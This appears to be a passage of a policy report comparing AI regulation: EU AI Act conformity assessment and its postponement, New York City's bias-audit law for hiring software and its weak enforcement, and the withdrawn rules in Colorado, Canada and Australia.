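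The final Act also requires some deployers to do their own assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys the hiring tool does not have to do this assessment. In 2021 the Commission had thought a separate assessment unnecessary because data protection law already required something similar.

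### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII sets out the alternative, in which a notified body does the judging:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and submits its quality management procedures and the system's technical documentation.
2. The notified body audits the quality management system and approves it or explains what is wrong.
3. It examines the documentation, with access to the data that the provider used for training and testing. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own.
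4. If it still cannot reach a conclusion, it can demand access to the model itself, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
6. It returns for periodic audits. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years and the notified body can renew it after a new assessment.

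The third and fourth steps are the main advantage over internal control because they let someone with no stake in the sale examine the evidence directly. They also make the Commission's estimate of one to two and a half days hard to believe for any system where the notified body uses these powers.

Which procedure applies depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
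| Hiring, credit, education and the other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services |
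| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law, usually a notified body |

A manufacturer in the last group may check its own product if the product's safety law allows this for companies that follow harmonised standards. To do so, it must also have followed standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. If a product's AI is also on the Annex III list, the manufacturer uses the procedure in the product law.

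Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

*Recital 125* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two reasons for sending so few systems to notified bodies: professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety, and the risks involved are different in nature. For example, someone who has spent a career testing pressure valves may know little about discrimination in recruitment. Outside regulated products, the recital makes an exception only for biometrics. It also presents the restriction as suitable "at least in an initial phase", so lawmakers did not mean it to be permanent.

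Article 43(6) lets the Commission end that phase without a new law by issuing a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The act can require notified bodies to assess systems for some or all of the other Annex III uses. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough competent notified bodies. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months.

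Both considerations will favour the existing arrangement for some time. Nobody can measure how well internal control works until providers have to use it, in December 2027. Notified bodies have little reason to hire experts in recruitment or credit scoring while no provider in those fields needs their approval. If the Commission waits for them to build that capacity before it requires outside checks, it could wait indefinitely. It could avoid this by announcing a date well in advance, or by starting with a single use such as hiring.

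### A trial run on an emotion recognition system

An academic exercise gives some idea of what a willing provider can achieve alone. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the software that reads emotions from faces in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes course according to the viewer's expression. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They examined only reliability and fairness. At least one other dimension also carried medium risk, but they ran out of time to examine it.

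The original software was no longer in development, so the team rebuilt it, assessed the copy, improved it and assessed it again. The rebuilt version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise and was right 54 per cent of the time. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The team found this problem only by testing, because the original documentation reported accuracy and did not show it. The training images also carried no information on sex, race or age, so nobody could have checked whether the software worked equally well across these groups.

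The team added a third collection of images, labelled all the faces by sex, race and age, and built a much larger model. The results improved:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Gap between women and men | Unknown | 3.6 percentage points |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Unknown | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Unknown | 46% |

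The comparison is loose because the team changed the test images as well as the model. Still, the change in images probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, and the labels exposed problems that had been invisible before.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new version satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. They judged the racial gap acceptable, though the software was right for about 70 per cent of white faces and 62 per cent of African-American ones. They did not correct the poor result for older people, because they could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They reported these decisions openly and said the age gap would need fixing before anyone used the software elsewhere. A company with a launch date to meet could make the same judgements and report them less openly.

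The exercise also fell well short of legal conformity, as its authors acknowledge. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption that a system complies. The team lacked the quality management system the Act requires, had no plan for monitoring the software after release, and did not carry out the formal conformity assessment. A provider would also have to make sure that the intended use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

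Emotion recognition belongs to the biometrics group, so its provider may use internal control only after applying standards or specifications that cover all the requirements. While these are missing, a company in the team's position could not lawfully certify itself, however good its tests were, and would need a notified body.

The finding about confidence also matters for notified bodies, because an assessor who had read only the original documentation would have seen a mediocre accuracy score and no sign that the software was close to guessing. Much of the value of an outside check will therefore depend on how often notified bodies run tests as well as reviewing documents.

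### Standards, assessors and the postponement

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act lacks. The Commission asks two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of standards would be available within three or four years.

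According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to develop harmonised standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, published in October 2026 while the rest were still in development, covers the provider's quality management system, so there is still no harmonised standard for a hiring tool itself. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

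Many member states were also slow to set up the authorities that designate assessors, known as notified bodies, and it is unclear how many bodies have been designated. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council tried to speed up designation by allowing a single application to cover both the AI Act and a product safety law. Notified bodies that already work under one of those product laws may also assess the AI in those products for now, if their earlier designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

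This temporary measure does not cover biometrics, which has no older product law whose assessors could be used. A provider of emotion recognition software will therefore need a newly designated body by December 2027, unless the missing standards are available first.

The Regulation gives these delays as the reason for postponing the high-risk duties:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
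| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU postpones the duties a second time.

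The amendment also lets more companies submit simplified technical documentation. Small companies could already do so, and according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, now can too. Notified bodies must accept the simplified form.

### The dispute over delay

Industry groups argued that companies could not reasonably comply with requirements that nobody had yet specified. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties delayed until standards and official guidance were available. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, asked for another year after that. The Computer & Communications Industry Association preferred fixed dates and got the ones it asked for. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that changing the timetable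 would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

Civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. BEUC objected to the delay and argued that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. The Commission had called its amendments technical and had not carried out a separate impact assessment, although EU guidelines call for one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact. As a result, the savings were estimated, but nobody calculated how much 16 more months without these duties would harm people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan.

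Industry's argument is strongest for biometrics. A provider of biometric systems must go to a notified body if there are no standards, and it could not lawfully sell a new system if there were no notified bodies either. The argument is also fairly good for AI in products, because the same shortage of assessors could have delayed the whole product. It is weaker for hiring, credit and the other uses that providers check themselves, because the Act does not require these providers to follow a standard and they can start on most of the work without one. The art installation team, for example, found and fixed serious faults with a questionnaire that predates the final Act.

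A company that did this would still risk an authority later disagreeing with the thresholds it had chosen. Lawmakers could have reduced that risk without postponing everything, for instance by starting the duties on time but suspending fines for providers that had documented a serious attempt to comply. South Korea took a similar approach with its grace period.

The delay in setting up national authorities is a more serious problem for the EU's approach. In 2021 the Commission defended internal checks on the assumption that well-funded authorities would follow them with systematic investigations. These authorities are to have the power to inspect systems, obtain data and source code, and order products off the market. If they are still short of staff in December 2027, most high-risk systems will have been checked only by the companies selling them.

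Systems already on sale may be exempt even from self-assessment. The duties apply to a system that reached the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, or if it is intended for public authorities, in which case the provider and deployer have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. The maker of a hiring tool could launch it in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without ever carrying out the conformity assessment, provided it left the design largely alone. This gives the maker a reason to put off a major redesign that might make the tool fairer.

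## New York City: compulsory outside audits of hiring software

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets employers use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor tests it for bias every year and the employer publishes the results. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows the maker of a hiring tool to check it alone. New York's city council passed its law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the others are breaking the law.

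### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law places duties on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, but none on the vendor that built it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of a city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are based elsewhere.

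Whether the law covers a tool depends on the word "substantially". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the agency that enforces the law, limits the word to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. A tool is covered, for example, if an employer gives its score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and a written test 25 per cent. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the same software is no longer covered, although it can still lead to an applicant's rejection.

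Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

The law applies only if the job is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is a remote job attached to one. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion. It doesn't cover software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, even if that software never suggests any women.

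### Auditors, notices and fines

The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement. The rule excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. A commenter in City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* pointed out that an early draft seemed to let an employer's own staff do the audit if they did not use the tool, and the department tightened the wording. The audited company or its vendor still pays the auditor. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

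Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. This notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the rule does not oblige the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overstates this provision by describing it as a right to opt out.

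A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Each day of use counts separately. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. It adds that the law is unclear on whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

### The arithmetic of an audit

An audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

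| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70 |

The auditor calculates this ratio for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, for 23 ratios in all. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't show up in the broader groups. In an example in the rule with 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. That figure is based on 7 successes among 17 women, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90.

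The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios for such small groups are unreliable. The auditor could therefore lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the city's own example. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader who knew the formula could calculate the ratio.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants and compares those rates. This can miss disparities among the top scorers, and few employers hire from the whole upper half. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

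### Why an audit is not a certificate

US employment lawyers usually compare an impact ratio with 0.8, the threshold in a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold. The tool in the EU example, which recommended 30 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women, would have a ratio of 0.87. Neither ratio proves or rules out discrimination by the employer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the federal agency for equal employment calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

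Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this benchmark or any other. The department says in its published answers that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit's results, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. One of the rule's model audits reports a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women on a tool that scores "culture fit", and the audit is still valid. An employer can therefore keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, provided it publishes the number.

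New York requires an outside party to measure hiring software, but it sets no criteria the software must meet and makes no one responsible for judging the results. The audits are therefore not certifications, which state that a system meets set criteria. Some auditors issue a verdict anyway. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, but they could find no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

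Setting a pass mark would create its own problem. A comment in the City of New York's *Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with any difference between groups. The objection is fair, because the calculation ignores qualifications. If the men who apply for an engineering job have more relevant experience than the women, a sound tool might produce a ratio of 0.70. The calculation also ignores age and disability, so excellent ratios do not show whether the tool rejects older applicants. A low ratio is best treated as a reason to investigate, but the law does not require an investigation.

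### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the audits. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found reports for 14 (about 5 per cent) and notices for 12 (about 4 per cent).

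The sample came mostly from employers that had hired graduates of Cornell University, so it leans towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies. The researchers also emailed the employers, and the total includes two more reports that they found this way. Even so, the total is very low for a city where many large employers use hiring software.

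It doesn't follow that 95 per cent were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. Applying the city's rule to each gives quite different answers:

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
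| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it still uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

In every case, an outsider sees only that no audit has been published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody without inside information can tell whether the absence of an audit is a violation. They could count the employers that complied, but could not tell how many were required to. The third reason, that an employer has decided the law does not apply to it, appears to be common. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 gave this reply. Some may well have been right, but the law gives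 outsiders no formal way to challenge the decision. This is a general weakness of rules that let companies classify themselves.

The fourth reason was plausible in the law's first months. Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023) reported that both employers and auditors were scrambling to comply when enforcement began.

### Why an employer might prefer silence

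An employer that publishes an audit showing a ratio of 0.70 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer the calculation that a discrimination claim would use. Withholding the audit risks a fine that starts at $500 and that the city may never impose. Wright and colleagues thought that lawyers might reasonably advise against publishing. They report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

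The published results fit that account. All but nine of the 386 impact ratios the students found were above 0.8, whereas auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Employers with good results may be the ones that publish. The researchers thought it unlikely that the audited tools were really that even-handed, but they could not rule it out.

Employers that disclose nothing are also the least exposed to complaints. The department asks anyone who complains to name the tool and describe the suspected violation. But applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so those who get no notice usually have nothing to report.

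The law has still had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The researchers thought the law was most likely to do good by making employers ask what their software does and whether they need it. Whether dropping the tools reduces discrimination depends on how fair the human recruiters are, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them.

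### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

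At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain 23 ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53 per cent. The low ratios all came from comparisons of racial groups or of combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men and women alone.

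The data behind the ratios were often poor. About 75 per cent of the reports used records of real applicants, 16 per cent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source in the other 9 per cent. The rule allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, but the department sets no requirements for creating test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats women.

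An employer may rely on an audit that pools real records from many users of the same tool, as long as the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. The pooled employers need not hire for similar jobs. Pooling produces larger samples, which helps with small groups, but it can hide the effect of one employer's unusually harsh cut-off.

Missing information was a larger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires the auditor to count them but leave them out of the calculation. Suppose, for example, that another 50 people applied through the hiring tool without stating their sex, and that all were women. The impact ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.47 if the tool rejected them all (28 of 150 women selected), and rise to 1.30 if it selected them all (78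 of 150).

Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely because it puts every unknown applicant in a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, so a published ratio of 0.85 is still only weak evidence that the true ratio is at least 0.8.

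Three firms produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group produced 20 per cent each, and BABL AI produced 16 per cent. This concentration could make audits more consistent, but it also lets one firm's habits affect a large share of the evidence. The researchers found identical results in reports posted by different employers, and DCI had produced all of those reports. Pooled data might be an innocent explanation, but the reason was not clear from the reports.

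Some failures clearly broke the rules. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86 per cent of the audits. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### The auditors' difficulties

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and much of the data, and the auditor has no legal right to either. The department also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's sex or race, for example from a name. This rule avoids a source of error but leaves auditors with the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found.

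Groves and colleagues' interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) attributes much of the difficulty to the rules, which largely leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two conscientious auditors with the same legal duty could therefore produce results that nobody can compare.

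Eticas.ai, a firm that built software to automate these audits, reached a similar view. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write that other cities should reconsider, among other things, the law's metrics, its data requirements and the groups it leaves out. The firm would probably gain from more demanding audits, but its criticisms match those of researchers with no commercial interest in them.

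### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

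The gap is more striking because the 32 companies had visibly tried to comply. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took them from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had published audits. The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. They remain unconfirmed because nobody has fully investigated them.

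The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's telephone line, and only 3 reached the right place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying, because applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain, and those who do may not get through.

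DLA Piper adds that the department did not use its own workbook for investigations or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. The Comptroller found that such actions were rare and that the department had not checked whether employers fixed the problems.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. Its resources may be limited, but its claim about evidence is weak because it had hardly looked, and the law's design keeps most violations hidden unless someone looks for them. Wright and colleagues believed that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems better,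 since nothing in the law's enforcement section requires a complaint.

The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of audits and greater use of the technology office. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, which were the steps most likely to uncover an employer that had published nothing.

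### Enforcement in 2026

Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, one of the three largest auditors, told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, and DLA Piper gave similar advice in January 2026. Both firms have services to sell to worried employers. In late August, stricter enforcement was still hypothetical. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warned that compliance could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. That month the department's public page, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed July 2023 as a future start date for enforcement.

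City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. The study could help establish how many employers use such tools, a figure missing from every estimate of compliance.

Connecticut has borrowed parts of New York's approach but not the compulsory audit. From October 2027, according to Cunningham and Witt, employers there must tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. The duty applies when the output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is broader than New York's test because the tool need not outweigh every other criterion. Courts may also consider an employer's testing for bias in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test their tools and show the results. Under New York's law, an employer with a bad result can face more risk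 from publishing it than from withholding it.

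## Colorado, Canada and Australia: compulsory rules withdrawn before they applied

Colorado, Canada and Australia each planned compulsory rules for high-impact AI but dropped them before they took effect. Colorado passed its rules in 2024 and replaced them in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. Australia's government proposed rules in September 2024 but never introduced a bill, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

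| | Colorado | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Senate Bill 24-205 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Ten mandatory guardrails |
| How far it got | Became law, but its main duties never began | Reached a parliamentary committee | Went out for public consultation |
| Who would have checked the AI | The company | The company, though a minister could order an audit | The company, an outside assessor or a public body |
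| What took its place | Compulsory notices, and human review on request | A voluntary code for generative AI | Voluntary guidance |

### What companies would have had to do

Colorado and Canada both relied on compulsory self-assessment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. An employer with a hiring tool would have had five main duties:

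1. run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001
2. complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool
3. review the tool every year to make sure it was not discriminating
4. tell applicants about the tool, and give those it helped to reject the main reasons and a chance to appeal
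5. report any discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days

The impact assessment had to describe the tool's purpose, data, performance and known limits, and how the employer would monitor it. It also had to analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. The employer could do the assessment itself or pay a third party to do it. As in the EU, the law set no numerical threshold for an acceptable tool. An employer whose tool selected women at 70 per cent of the rate for men would have had to consider the disparity and act with reasonable care, which New York's audit law does not require.

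If a company had done all this, courts would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company could also have defended itself by showing that it complied with a recognised risk framework and had taken steps to find and correct violations. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 might have helped with that defence, although the act did not require one.

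Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy package. Companies would have had to work out whether a system was high-impact, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the results, and publish a plain description of the system. An outside check would have come only if the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and ordered the company to hire an independent auditor. The minister could also have ordered the company to audit itself. Fines for neglecting these duties could have reached C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

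Australia's proposal came closest to certification. Nine of its ten guardrails covered matters such as risk management, data, testing, human control and record-keeping. The tenth was a conformity assessment to show that the system met the other nine. The consultation paper allowed for assessment by the developer, an independent body or a public authority. The government never decided who would assess which systems, so the proposal could have led to compulsory certification for some systems or self-assessment for all of them.

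### Which systems the rules would have covered

Canada's bill at first defined a high-impact system only as one that met criteria in regulations, which the government would write after Parliament had passed the law. A company that read the bill in 2022 could see the fines but not whether its hiring tool was covered. In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed a list of seven classes:

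- decisions about employment
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and at what price
- biometric identification, and the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content online
- healthcare and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- assistance to the police

The list settled the question for the hiring tool, but it came more than a year after the bill was introduced and still needed the committee's approval.

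Australia proposed general principles instead of a list of uses. A developer would have considered how severely a system could affect people's rights, health, safety or legal position, and how many people it could affect. The government also suggested covering the most capable general-purpose models regardless of their use. The principles could have covered new uses more easily than a list, but each company would have had to judge its own case, as with South Korea's test of a "significant" effect.

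Colorado's 2024 act classified an AI system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. These were decisions that materially affected someone's access to education, work, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services or essential government services, or the cost or terms of these.

### Opposition and delay

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the act on 17 May 2024 but asked lawmakers to change it. He objected that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry pushed back strongly, and Polis set up a working group to propose revisions.

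Lawmakers tried to amend the act in their regular session in 2025 and again in a special session that August, but they could agree only on a delay. BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), which the auditing firm later updated, reports that the start date moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and that every duty stayed in place. Companies therefore spent most of a year preparing for rules that the governor hoped to replace.

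In Canada, some critics of the bill wanted stronger regulation. Civil society groups complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing it, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would also regulate it. Technology companies thought that the bill's definitions were too vague and that its classes would cover low-risk uses. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. It lapsed along with all other unfinished government bills. Because it was not voted down, its end is little evidence of which side had the better argument.

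Australian business groups argued that existing laws covered most harms from AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, took a similar view in August 2025. It recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had found where existing law fell short, and treating AI-specific rules as a last resort. This order makes sense if the reviews take place and the government acts on them, but without a deadline it is harder to tell whether the guardrails have been paused or abandoned.

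### The lawsuit in Colorado

On 9 April 2026 the AI company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's 2024 act. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that xAI's main argument was based on the constitutional protection of free speech. The company said the act stopped developers from producing speech the state disliked and forced them to build the state's views into their systems.

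Two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side. This was apparently the government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since President Trump issued an executive order against such laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

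The second point reads more into the act than its text supports. The act exempted AI whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That exemption could have covered a program that advertised a job more widely. Applying it to a program that ranked applicants by race would be much harder, because ranking doesn't expand the pool. The first point is more serious, because a company that adjusts its tool to close a gap between groups may have to consider race or sex. No court has ruled on either point.

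The state did little to contest the lawsuit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the attorney general, Phil Weiser, as already sceptical of the act. Weiser joined xAI in asking for a pause, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) granted it on 27 April. The order bars him from opening investigations into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

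That order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so it could protect companies that break the new law in its first months. How long the protection lasts depends partly on xAI's filing deadline, which is ambiguous. xAI has 28 days to file from the "final adoption" of rules for the 2024 act "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new law and arrived at 11 June 2026. The 28 days could also start when the attorney general adopts final rules under the new law, which would put the deadline months later. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026), a summary of the case, listed it as ongoing on 1 June.

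The lawsuit did not give lawmakers the idea of replacing the 2024 act, though it may have hurried them. They introduced the replacement on 1 May, four days after the court's order, but the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill dated March, had already proposed to repeal the act's provisions and write new ones about automated decisions. Federal pressure is harder to rule out, since the executive order dates from December 2025, before the draft. Polis's own doubts predate both the draft and the executive order.

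### What Colorado removed and what it kept

The replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* moves the company's main duties from before a decision to after it:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Required | Removed |
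| Impact assessment and yearly review | Required | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
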